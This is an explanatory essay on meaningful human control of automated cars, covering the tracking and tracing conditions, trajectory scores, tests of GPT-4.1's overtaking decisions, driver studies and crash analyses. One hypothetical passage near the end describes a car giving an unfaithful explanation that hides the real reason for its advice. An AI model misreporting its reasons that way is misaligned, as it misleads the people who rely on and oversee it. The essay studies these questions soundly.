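Veluwenkamp considers three responses. A defender could insist that some reasons belong to particular people, which many consequentialists deny. A defender could also return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but the theory would then lose its support from Fischer and Ravizza. Or a defender could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and leave that to the tracing condition. Veluwenkamp prefers the last option, and it does seem to require the fewest concessions. We would then use a car's responsiveness to the cyclist's safety to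 judge whether the car is fit to be on the road, and use the tracing condition to identify who is responsible for it.

Once tracking no longer concerns any particular person's reasons, however, it requires only that the machine behave well, and tracing has to provide all the human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also have to redescribe the unlawful attack, which met their tracking condition only because the weapon served one commander's purposes.

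### When the reasons run out

Even if everyone agreed on which reasons the car should track, those reasons might not determine what it should do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination* and argues that it has been overlooked in theories of meaningful human control.

He relies on Joseph Raz, who thought that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equally good either. Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If two options are exactly equal, any small improvement to one makes it the better choice. Yet a slightly higher salary for the lawyer needn't make law the better choice. The cyclist case may be similar. If the reasons for crossing and waiting were exactly balanced, one more minute of delay for the passenger should make crossing the better choice, but it isn't obvious that it would.

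Kozlovski examines three proposals for tracking and finds that none of them handles cases where reasons fail to settle a choice. Tracking only normative reasons doesn't help, because those are often the reasons that leave the choice open. Giving the car a "moral operational design domain", a fixed boundary around the reasons it may consider, doesn't help either. The boundary could stop the car from judging its passenger's choice of destination, but the reasons inside it can still fail to settle a choice.

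In the third case, he criticizes the proximity scale. He reads it as giving each reason a value, which would require a common unit that may not exist. He illustrates how absurd this can get with an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages and bad conditions. The officer could negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. If a computer assigned a number to each consideration and calculated the ideal response, the result would be more precise than the situation allows.

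The point about the mutiny is convincing, but the criticism of the scale is partly unfair. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only relative position matters, and one can order reasons by distance without a unit for their weight. The scale has another problem that is worse in one respect, which is that its two rules will usually produce a single answer whether or not the reasons support one, so a designer may never learn that the choice was open.

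Kozlovski understands tracking as requiring the system to work out from the reasons which action to take, and no system can do that if the reasons don't determine one. A weaker understanding seems possible. A car that waits when the reasons permit either option hasn't failed to respond to them. It fails if it does something they forbid, or if, like the snow classifier, it relies on something irrelevant, such as choosing between permitted options based on whether the passenger is a company director.

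Someone or something still has to choose between the options. Baum and colleagues' program picks at random between duties it hasn't ranked, which is a fair way to break a tie but an odd way to treat options that differ as much as these. Kozlovski mentions several alternatives without endorsing one. Designers might adopt a more precise standard, accepting that their choice of it is partly arbitrary. They might have the system detect open choices and pass them to a person. Or they might build on Ruth Chang's view that people faced with such options can commit themselves to one, which gives them a new reason for it.

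Handing the choice to a person is feasible at 5 km/h because there is plenty of time to ask. But the person in the car is the passenger, who gains from crossing and bears little of the risk. Chang's idea might work better if a public authority made the commitment. If a legislature openly decides that automated cars will pass very slow cyclists when they can see far enough ahead, that decision gives the car a human reason to track where there was none. Cyclists can also object to the decision before any car pulls out.

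## Measuring how well a vehicle responds to human reasons

A legislature that allows automated cars to pass very slow cyclists will want to check whether a car responds to that decision. The tracking condition describes what the car must do, but not how to measure it. Researchers in automated driving, many of them at Delft University of Technology, have tried to develop measures. Some score how well a planned manoeuvre fits several people's reasons, some test whether a model's choice changes when it receives reasons, and some ask drivers how much control they feel they have. A car can do well on one measure and badly on another.

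### A first formula

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, defined meaningful human control as the sum of tracking and tracing. Tracking was the sum of two terms, one for the reason to drive safely and one for the reason to finish the trip quickly. The safety term rose as the car left more room and fell as it went faster. The time term fell the longer the car took to pass. In their simulation, a car met a weaving cyclist 200 times. It allowed a little more room after each bad pass, and bad passes became rarer.

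Because the terms are added, a quicker trip can make up for less safety, and good tracking can make up for poor tracing, although the theory requires both. Calvert and Mecacci call their choice of an equally weighted sum arbitrary. They also left out laws and social norms because they considered them too complex, so their formula has no term for the rule against crossing a solid line.

### The 2025 trajectory score

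Suryana and colleagues included the rule by treating the policymaker as one of the people whose reasons count. Their score for a candidate trajectory is:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b α_ib F_ib(T)

The symbols mean the following:

- **T** is the trajectory, a list of the car's planned positions, speeds and directions at equally spaced moments.
- **i** picks out one of the *n* agents, the people or groups whose reasons count.
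- **wᵢ** is the weight of agent *i*. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The whole list of weights is **w**.
- **b** picks out one of agent *i*'s reasons.
- **α_ib** is the share of agent *i*'s weight that goes to reason *b*. Each agent's shares also add up to 1.
- **F_ib(T)** is how well the trajectory satisfies that reason, from 0 to 1. The software gives a mark at each moment, taking the movements of other road users into account, and F is the average of those marks.
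- **B(w)** is a balance factor that penalises unequal weights. It is 1 when the weights match an ideal distribution, normally equal shares, and 0 when any agent has no weight.

Suppose the cyclist, the passenger and the traffic authority each have one reason, so that every α is 1. The cyclist wants to feel safe, the passenger wants to arrive on time, and the authority wants cars to stay behind the line. Suppose also that waiting satisfies these reasons to degrees of 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0, and overtaking satisfies them to degrees of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3.

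With weights of 0.4 for the cyclist and 0.3 for each of the others, and leaving B aside for now, waiting wins:

- waiting: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.72
- overtaking: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.68

If the manufacturer moves 0.1 of the weight from the authority to the passenger, overtaking scores higher, 0.74 to 0.64, even though nothing on the road has changed. With the cyclist's weight fixed at 0.4, the choice switches to overtaking once the passenger's weight rises above about 0.33.

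The moral question is therefore how to set the weights. Deciding whether the car should cross the line requires a reason to give the passenger's time a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.3, and the formula doesn't supply one. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prescribe ethically appropriate weights, and they leave finding a principled method to future work. Anyone who thinks that a solid line rules out such weighing would reject every set of weights.

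The score at least makes the disagreement visible. A regulator could require a manufacturer to publish its weights, and cyclists could object to them. Suryana and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a car's choice to the weights that may have produced it. This reveals much less than publishing the weights would, because very different sets of weights can lead to the same choice. In the example, any car overtakes if the passenger's weight exceeds the authority's by more than a seventh of the cyclist's.

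### What the balance factor can change

The balance factor exists because a car that gives somebody's reasons no weight at all is not tracking them. In full, it is:

B(w) = (1 − √[Σᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ √[Σᵢ (wᵢ*)²]) × the smallest wᵢ/wᵢ*

Here wᵢ* is agent *i*'s ideal weight, which is one third for each of three agents. The part in brackets shrinks as the weights move away from the ideal, and the last part shrinks as any single agent's weight approaches zero.

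(The published example doesn't match this formula. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Suryana and colleagues report a B of 0.487, but the formula gives 0.404. Leaving out the division by √[Σᵢ (wᵢ*)²] gives exactly 0.487, so the example probably comes from an earlier version or from a slip.)

B depends only on the weights, so for any one set of weights it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. It can change the trajectories' ranking only by making every score zero, which produces a tie.

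| Weights: cyclist, passenger, authority | Waiting, before B | Overtaking, before B | B | Waiting, final | Overtaking, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B therefore does little to protect anyone. If the authority has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0, B is tiny but positive, and the car overtakes just as it would if the authority didn't exist. Adjusting B can't help while the weights are fixed, though Suryana and colleagues write that changing the weights may not be enough to change the selected manoeuvre, and that B may sometimes need adjusting as well.

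It can matter if someone compares scores from *different* sets of weights. The highest figure in the two middle rows is 0.74 (for overtaking) before B and 0.60 (for waiting) after it. A designer who searched for the highest score over both weights and trajectories would therefore tend to choose equal weights. But equal weights are also a contestable moral position, since they count a passenger's punctuality as much as a cyclist's safety.

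### Why the closest pass scored highest

In the published simulation, the car chose among four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake had the highest score and staying behind had the lowest. Suryana and colleagues say the framework reveals tensions and doesn't endorse breaking the law. Still, the closest pass's top score needs some explanation, because the score is supposed to measure respect for human reasons.

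This is partly because a wider gap takes the car further into the opposite lane, which lowers the policymaker's score, and partly because the functions behind F penalise deviations gently. If their distances are in metres, each metre the car comes inside the cyclist's safety threshold lowers her mark for spacing at that moment by only about 18 per cent. A car a full lane's width out of position still gets about 0.5 from the policymaker.

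Averaging over time softens the penalties further. If a car frightened the cyclist enough to drop her score to 0 for one second, but her score was 1 for the other nineteen, the average would be 0.95. People don't usually discount a near miss because the rest of the ride was pleasant. It would be better to use the cyclist's lowest score, or to rule out any trajectory that falls below a minimum for her safety before comparing the rest.

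The functions can also misrepresent the reasons they stand for. Suryana and colleagues note that their policymaker's score falls gradually as the car leaves its lane, whereas a police officer may think that a car has either broken the rule or kept it. The choice of function, like the choice of weights, can therefore be a moral judgement made as a technical setting, and it is harder to notice in the function than in the weights.

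### Testing whether reasons change the choice

Even with perfect weights and functions, a high score for one trajectory would show only that the manoeuvre *fits* people's reasons. Under the original weights, a car that always waits behind cyclists because it can't do anything else still scores 0.72 for waiting. To track reasons, it would also have to behave differently when the reasons were different.

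*CARE-Drive* measures sensitivity to human reasons by giving three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an image of the road from the driver's position and a text giving the speeds, distances and surrounding traffic. The car had been behind a cyclist for 24 seconds, and the model had to decide whether to overtake or stay behind. The researchers asked the model each version of the question 30 times.

Some prompts gave the model only its role, which was to make decisions for an automated vehicle. Others added a policy containing 13 kinds of human reason drawn from the interviews with specialists, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness. Under the policy, the model had to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the other reasons against one another. Within each group, some prompts also included an instruction to reason step by step, or to set out the benefits and risks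 of both options before choosing.

No model overtook without the reasons. Given the reasons, the full GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also included instructions on how to reason. The smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, never overtook with the reasons alone and overtook at most 11 times with further instructions.

The researchers say that they don't claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions. That seems too cautious about the text as a whole, because the decision changed when they added it to an otherwise identical prompt. But it is unclear which part of the text was responsible. The model always received all 13 reasons together, so the results don't show whether the cyclist's comfort made any difference. The policy also implied that traffic law was one consideration among several, and the model may have taken this as permission to break the law.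 One could test the effect of that permission by including it in another group of prompts without the reasons, and then test the effect of each reason by removing the 13 one at a time.

The agreement with expert opinion is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the interviewed specialists had favoured overtaking, and the researchers selected the model and prompt style that most often gave the same answer, so their selection partly determined the agreement they were measuring.

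### Which circumstances moved the model

Next, the researchers kept GPT-4.1, the list of reasons and the instruction to compare both options, but added an oncoming vehicle. They tested 120 combinations of circumstances, again with 30 runs each, and fitted a statistical model to estimate each change's separate effect. The baseline is an oncoming vehicle 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, an unhurried passenger, 12 seconds of following and no limit on the length of the explanation.

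| Change from the baseline | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind the car | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The effect of the oncoming vehicle is the most reassuring, because the model overtook much more often when the gap was longer and overtaking was therefore safer.

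The passenger's hurry is a weak reason to overtake, but it made overtaking less likely, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Perhaps the model treated talk of hurry as a warning that somebody was pressing it to take risks. That might be sensible, but the model would then be responding to something other than the passenger's reason.

Following time made no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the cyclist's unease, because she had reason to be uneasy in every condition. The researchers say cyclists become uncomfortable at 10 seconds, and the shortest following time they tested was 12. To find out whether her unease matters to the model, they would have to include a car that has only just arrived behind her, or state that she is relaxed.

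When there was oncoming traffic, a vehicle behind the car made overtaking more likely, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. In an earlier stage of the same study, where the opposite lane was empty, a vehicle behind made overtaking less likely. With short explanations, the model overtook in 29 of 30 runs when nobody was behind and in 1 of 30 when somebody was. With unlimited explanations, the number fell from 23 to 12. It is hard to think of a moral reason why a following driver should count in favour of overtaking when there is oncoming traffic and against it when there is none.

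The length of the explanation had the largest effect on the odds of overtaking, though the low baseline in the table hides it. With the oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, the fitted model implies that asking for a short explanation cuts the chance of overtaking from 74 to about 4 per cent. The length of an answer is not a reason for or against crossing a line. A short answer may leave the model less room to think, so that it defaults to caution. But the manufacturer must then choose between short answers and answers that arrive too late. The unlimited answers, which supply most of the evidence of sensitivity, took between 17 and 20 seconds on average, and by then the gap the model was judging would have closed.

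The model took 4 to 6 seconds to give short answers, which the researchers used when they connected it to a moving car in a simulator. The car overtook when the opposite lane was empty and waited when a vehicle was approaching. This was sensible, but a program with the single rule "overtake if the lane is empty" would have done the same. The percentages also come from a 2025 model, chosen partly because newer ones cost more, so they will probably become outdated before the method does.

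### How much control drivers feel

Neither measure involves asking anyone in the car. A passenger might feel ignored by a vehicle with an excellent trajectory score, or feel fully in control of one that doesn't respond to anything he wants.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied how much control 24 drivers felt they had in a simulator. Each wore a virtual reality headset and drove nine runs of about 1.4 kilometres along a rural road, overtaking slower vehicles while facing oncoming traffic. The car kept a constant speed. In eight of the runs, automation helped the driver steer along a prerecorded path. At one point this path led into a motorcyclist, and the driver had to steer away without any warning from the automation.

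The study compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under *shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously. Under *traded control*, the automation stops steering when the driver pushes hard enough, and resumes after the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

After each automated run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had enough control, that the vehicle understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. The researchers compared these ratings with what the drivers did, such as how quickly they reacted to the failure and how strongly they and the automation pushed against each other.

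The data confirmed one of the 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the vehicle understood them. Running 15 tests raises the risk of a false positive, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a result this strong (p = 0.001). Some of the other links may also exist, since a sample of 24 drivers could be too small to detect them.

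However, the automation did not understand drivers' intentions. It followed the same kind of fixed path whoever was driving, and its settings didn't adapt. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to make drivers feel understood just by tuning the steering carefully. This is useful for making a comfortable car, but it is also a good reason not to accept the rating as evidence of tracking, because a manufacturer could raise the rating by softening the steering without making the car any more responsive.

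The main surprise was that drivers who rated their control more highly tended to react later, when the researchers had expected them to react sooner. Feeling in control may have made these drivers complacent. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control went with both faster reactions and higher ratings than traded control. But complacency remains possible, because their analysis of the ratings had already adjusted for the type of control. Shared control could make everybody faster and more confident, while the more confident drivers within each type still reacted more slowly. George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. The link between ratings and reaction times (p = 0.014) is weaker than the one for steering conflict, and with so many tests it could be due to chance.

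Shared control did better in the direct comparison. Drivers reacted faster, never had to push as hard and had more time left before they would have hit the motorcyclist. The reaction times should be read with some caution, because the researchers used different signals to detect the start of a reaction in the two types of control. The time left before a collision doesn't have that problem, but the difference there was only modestly significant. Drivers also seemed to feel more in control under shared control, but the researchers had not predicted this and leave it for later studies to confirm.

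George and colleagues say that feeling in control doesn't show that a driver is in control. Interviews with drivers of real cars support this distinction. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 users of Tesla's driving software for remarks about safety and trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted in each case. The car had failed to do so in all 37 remarks about feeling unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking because he kept a foot near the accelerator and could override it.

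These counts only cover what people happened to mention, so they don't show how often such things occur on the road. They do suggest that complaints are more informative than satisfaction. If a driver feels unsafe, the car has probably failed to respond to something the driver wanted, but a driver who feels safe may just be confident of catching the car's mistakes.

Everyone in these two studies was also in the driver's seat. A driver who passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare may report full control and a strong sense that the car understood him, even if the pass frightened the cyclist. George and colleagues want later experiments to include other road users. Researchers could put a second person on a stationary bicycle, give them a headset showing the same simulated road, and ask both people to rate the pass.

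## The tracing condition: a person who understands and answers for the system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *tracing condition* requires somebody involved in designing or using a system to both understand it and answer for it. Otherwise, there can be a responsibility gap. For example, a driver who feels in full control during a close pass may have no idea what the car would do at the next bend, and she may assume that the manufacturer would take the blame if the car did something terrible.

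### From the drunk driver to the pilot

The idea comes from cases that don't involve intelligent machines. Suppose a drunk driver causes a serious crash. He is too drunk at that moment to control the car or judge the danger, and if only that moment counted, he would have an excuse. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink when he knew that he would be driving and what might happen. His responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, he would have been just as incapable at the wheel, but the responsibility would trace back to the person who drugged him.

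What a person understood at the earlier moment therefore matters a great deal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the details from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a decision-making process be the agent's own. To make a process her own, an agent has to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to her for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin doesn't control how it lands, but she can't blame the coin, because she knew it was random and decided to rely on it.

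With an autonomous system, the earlier choice and the later harm often involve different people, with machines in between. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach these cases through the example of an airline pilot. Modern airliners carry a collision avoidance system that steers them away from nearby aircraft. In a split-second emergency the pilot should normally defer to it, though he can override it, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden his own. If the system leaves him no way to avoid a collision, he is at that moment as helpless as the drunk driver. But van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot must check beforehand whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have somebody check for him. If he could have done so and didn't, his responsibility traces back to that failure.

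He can't check everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did a bad job and he had no way of knowing, responsibility may pass to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. The Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show the consequences of neglecting this duty. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, list among the causes that the pilots did not know the aircraft had a new automatic control system. Without that knowledge, even diligent pilots could hardly have checked it. By the same reasoning, responsibility for their ignorance lies with the people who designed, tested and approved the aircraft.

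### What the person has to understand

In full, the condition requires at least one person in the system's design or use who

1. understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it, and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

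An engineer working on the car behind the cyclist would meet the first part if she knew how far ahead the car can detect a motorcycle, and what this means on a road with a dip. She would meet the second if she also knew that, if the car pulled out in front of a motorcycle hidden in the dip, the rider could rightly blame her.

The commander who knowingly used an unlawful weapon met both parts, which is partly why she is so clearly to blame.

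The technical part can be very demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can obey the law on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could take it over, whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately, and how much training its operators have had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure tells them to. They also cite evidence that relying on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility, so a legal duty to accept responsibility may not be enough to satisfy the second part either.

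The second part also contains a puzzle. If I am responsible only when I understand that others can rightly blame me, and they can rightly blame me only when I am responsible, it is hard to see how my responsibility could begin. It probably begins with a role. A job or a licence can make somebody answerable for the car's overtaking before she has thought about it, and she can then come to understand that she is answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that responsibility depends partly on a person's place in a recognised structure of duties. But if so, we can't use the tracing condition to work out who *ought* to answer for the car, because a legislature or a company has to decide that first.

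### Programmers who know and commanders who care

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the tracing condition fails even though everybody means well. The programmers of a weapon know exactly how limited it is but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it. Together, the two groups have all the understanding that the condition requires, but there is still a responsibility gap because no single person both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

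Understanding the system and answering for it are each of little use without the other. An engineer who knows that the car can't see into dips, but regards overtaking as the driver's business, has no particular reason to restrict it. A driver who accepts the blame for a collision, but believes that the car sees everything, has no reason to look up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as identify somebody to blame after one.

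The wording of the condition leaves a loophole, though. The programmers could surely work out that people might blame them, so they are "in a position to understand" it. Read literally, the condition would then be satisfied and there would be no gap. In discussing the case, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more: somebody must be *aware* that others will attribute the machine's behaviour to them. This stricter reading suits prevention, because a programmer who could have felt responsible but didn't won't have fixed anything. The looser reading seems better for blame, because under the stricter one a company could escape responsibility by never thinking about it.

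### Three crashes

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, found much the same split in three crashes of partly automated cars. The first was the 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to detect a lorry. In the second, another Tesla hit a parked police car in California in 2018. In the third, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her six seconds before impact and calculated that it needed to brake 1.3 seconds before impact. But its emergency braking was off and it had no way to alert the operator, who was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact.

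Calvert and colleagues think the drivers could be expected to know that others would hold them responsible, but doubt that they met the first part of the condition, understanding the system. To understand a partly automated car, you have to know whether you could step in when it fails, and people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs intervention. Calvert, Johnsen and George cite takeover times of 2 to 26 seconds. At the 30 km/h limit on the cyclist's road, a car travels about 17 metres in 2 seconds and more than 200 metres in 26.

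The manufacturers, on this analysis, had the opposite problem. They knew the limits of their systems, since they had warned drivers about them, but used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame, so nobody met both parts of the tracing condition.

The verdict on the drivers is convincing, but the verdict on the manufacturers is less so. A company that publishes a disclaimer knows that people might blame it, even if it disputes that the blame would be legitimate. A warning to stay attentive shows that the company knew its sensors might fail, but it doesn't show that the company knew what its customers were capable of. If the research on supervision is right, the manufacturers may also have failed the first part of the condition, by misjudging the human part of the system. This matters for the remedy, because if a company accepted every complaint but still relied on drivers to react in two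 seconds, its cars would keep having the same accidents.

It is also unclear whose job it is to improve drivers' understanding. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars. Some examiners questioned whether there should be any training for these systems, and the group urged designers not to make supervision one of a driver's main tasks.

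More intervention doesn't obviously make drivers feel more responsible, either. George and colleagues predicted that simulator drivers who took over more often, or departed further from the automation's path, would rate their feeling of responsibility higher. Their data supported neither prediction, though the sample was small. The rating is also a rough measure of the second part, since a driver can feel responsible for the steering without considering whether the motorcyclist could rightly blame her.

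### The evaluation cascade

An approval authority can't wait for crashes to find out whether anybody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe an *evaluation cascade*, a table for scoring a system in advance. It covers four matters, which amount to these questions:

- **A.** How far does anyone exert operational control over the vehicle?
- **B.** How far is a human involved?
- **C.** How well can that person understand and use the system?
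- **D.** How well can that person understand their moral responsibility for it?

An assessor scores each candidate on each question, using a six-point scale that seems to run from 0 to 5, and keeps only the highest score for each question. The assessor then works down the list, carrying forward the lowest score so far, so the final score after D is the lowest of the four. In a published trial on a car that either a human or the automation could drive, the scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final score was 2 out of 5.

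Taking the lowest score improves on Calvert and Mecacci's formula, in which good tracking could make up for poor tracing. A system now scores low if the driver doesn't understand the car, even if operational control is excellent. The order of the questions doesn't affect the final score, but it lets a designer see where the score first dropped.

The trouble is that the highest scores can come from different people. Here is the table filled in for a partly automated car behind the cyclist, with invented scores:

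| Question | Person in the driver's seat | Engineer | Approval official | Highest | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B. Human involvement | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| C. Understanding the system | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| D. Understanding their responsibility | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The car gets 4 out of 5 even though the driver accepts responsibility for a system she doesn't understand, and the engineer who does understand it accepts hardly any. This is the same split as between the commander and the programmer.

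In symbols, with *s*(*p*, *q*) for person *p*'s score on question *q*, the cascade calculates

final score = min over *q* of [max over *p* of *s*(*p*, *q*)].

The tracing condition needs the operations in the other order for C and D. For each person, take the lower of the two scores, and only then look for the person who does best:

tracing score = max over *p* of [min of *s*(*p*, C) and *s*(*p*, D)].

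The driver and the engineer each get 1 and the official gets 2, so the tracing score is 2. Calculated this way, the score can never be higher than the cascade's result for C and D, and it is lower whenever the understanding and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. The references to "that agent" in the table's description suggest that its designers may have had one person in mind. If so, they only need to change the rule for combining the scores.

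The scores are subjective, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the table a compressed version of the concept that users can expand. An assessor should probably describe several situations to the driver, such as a motorcycle in a dip, and ask what the car would do in each, rather than ask how well she understands the car. The commanders in the failure case would have given themselves the top score.

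### Answering for a recommendation

Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap, only one of which is about blame. In a *culpability* gap, nobody can fairly be blamed for the cyclist's injury. In an *active responsibility* gap, nobody was aware, able and motivated enough to prevent it. In a *public accountability* gap, officials can't explain a public decision, such as the approval of the car, to the citizens it affects. In a *moral accountability* gap, people lose the ability to explain their own actions to one another. An example is a driver who tapped "yes" when the car offered to overtake, and who can only tell the cyclist that the car suggested it.

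Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such a driver needs the system's reasons. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To close responsibility gaps, there often has to be a person who is directly responsible for the particular decision that a system supports.
2. People are responsible for a decision only if they know enough about what they are deciding.
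3. Somebody who decides on the basis of a system's recommendation knows enough only if an explanation of the recommendation is available to them.
4. Explanations that give reasons are especially well suited to this.

The argument is most persuasive when the person and the system disagree. Suppose the driver would rather wait, and the car recommends crossing the line. If she sees only the recommendation, she can't tell whether the car has detected something she missed or has failed to detect the driveway behind the hedge. If the car also displays its reasons, that the cyclist is uneasy and the opposite lane is clear for 200 metres, she can look at the cyclist, the lane and the hedge before she agrees or refuses. Either way, she can explain her decision to the cyclist afterwards.

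The third premise is less convincing when there is no disagreement. A doctor can answer for relying on a blood test without being able to explain its chemistry, if she knows how often it is wrong. Like the person who tosses a coin, she answers for her decision to rely on it. A driver could likewise answer for a general policy of accepting the car's recommendations if the car had a good record on roads like this one. But the driver can't tell from a good record whether today is one of the exceptions, which is what she needs to know once she has noticed the hedge.

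The car's reasons help the driver only if its explanation is faithful. Suppose the car cites the cyclist's unease, but it changed its advice because the company director was on board. The driver checks the cyclist and the road, accepts the reasons as her own, and approves, so she can answer for this crossing. But she now believes that the car responds to nervous cyclists. On the next journey, with nobody important on board, she trusts it to detect that a beginner is frightened, but it fails to do so.

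An unfaithful explanation can therefore be worse for tracing than no explanation. A driver without one knows that she doesn't understand the car, but a driver who believed a false explanation would sincerely report that she does. An assessor who relied on her report would then give her a high score on question C.

This needn't leave a responsibility gap, however. If she could not have discovered that the explanation was false, she is in the same position as the man with the drugged tea, and we should consider the responsibility of whoever supplied it. A manufacturer that supplies explanations without testing whether they predict the car's behaviour has chosen to let its customers rely on them, and it can answer for that choice.

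### Whether two people can share the job

Requiring one person to meet both parts may seem unrealistic for a large system. No one person at a car company understands the cameras, planner, training data and customers all in detail. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, draws on Ekelhof's argument that control over weapons is distributed across military decision-making, and finds it striking that one framework for such weapons considers no human except the operator. Restatements of the tracing condition also differ slightly. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) still requires at least one human to meet both parts, while *Meaningful human control* (2021) begins with one agent and then refers to the "relevant person or persons" who must be able to understand the system.

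The phrase "in a position to understand" is a compromise. The company's head of safety has to know that the car can't see into dips, be able to get the details from people who have them, and know that dealing with the problem is her job. She doesn't have to know how the camera software works. The technical knowledge can then be spread across a team, much as the pilot's checks are spread across engineers and mechanics, as long as somebody knows both that the limitation exists and that it is theirs to deal with. For the programmers and commanders, a frank briefing on what the weapon couldn't do might have been enough.

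A company could abuse this arrangement by appointing a head of safety, briefing her thoroughly and having her sign a statement accepting responsibility, but giving her no power to delay a release. She would meet both parts of the tracing condition but be little more than a scapegoat. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for the similar position of a driver who is blamed for something she couldn't control.

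The wording of the tracing condition doesn't rule this out, because a person can understand a system without being able to change it. The longer list of requirements that George and colleagues used for their questionnaire is better, since it also requires that humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. For the overtaking car, a regulator could require that whoever signs for the software can also withdraw it from every car on the road.
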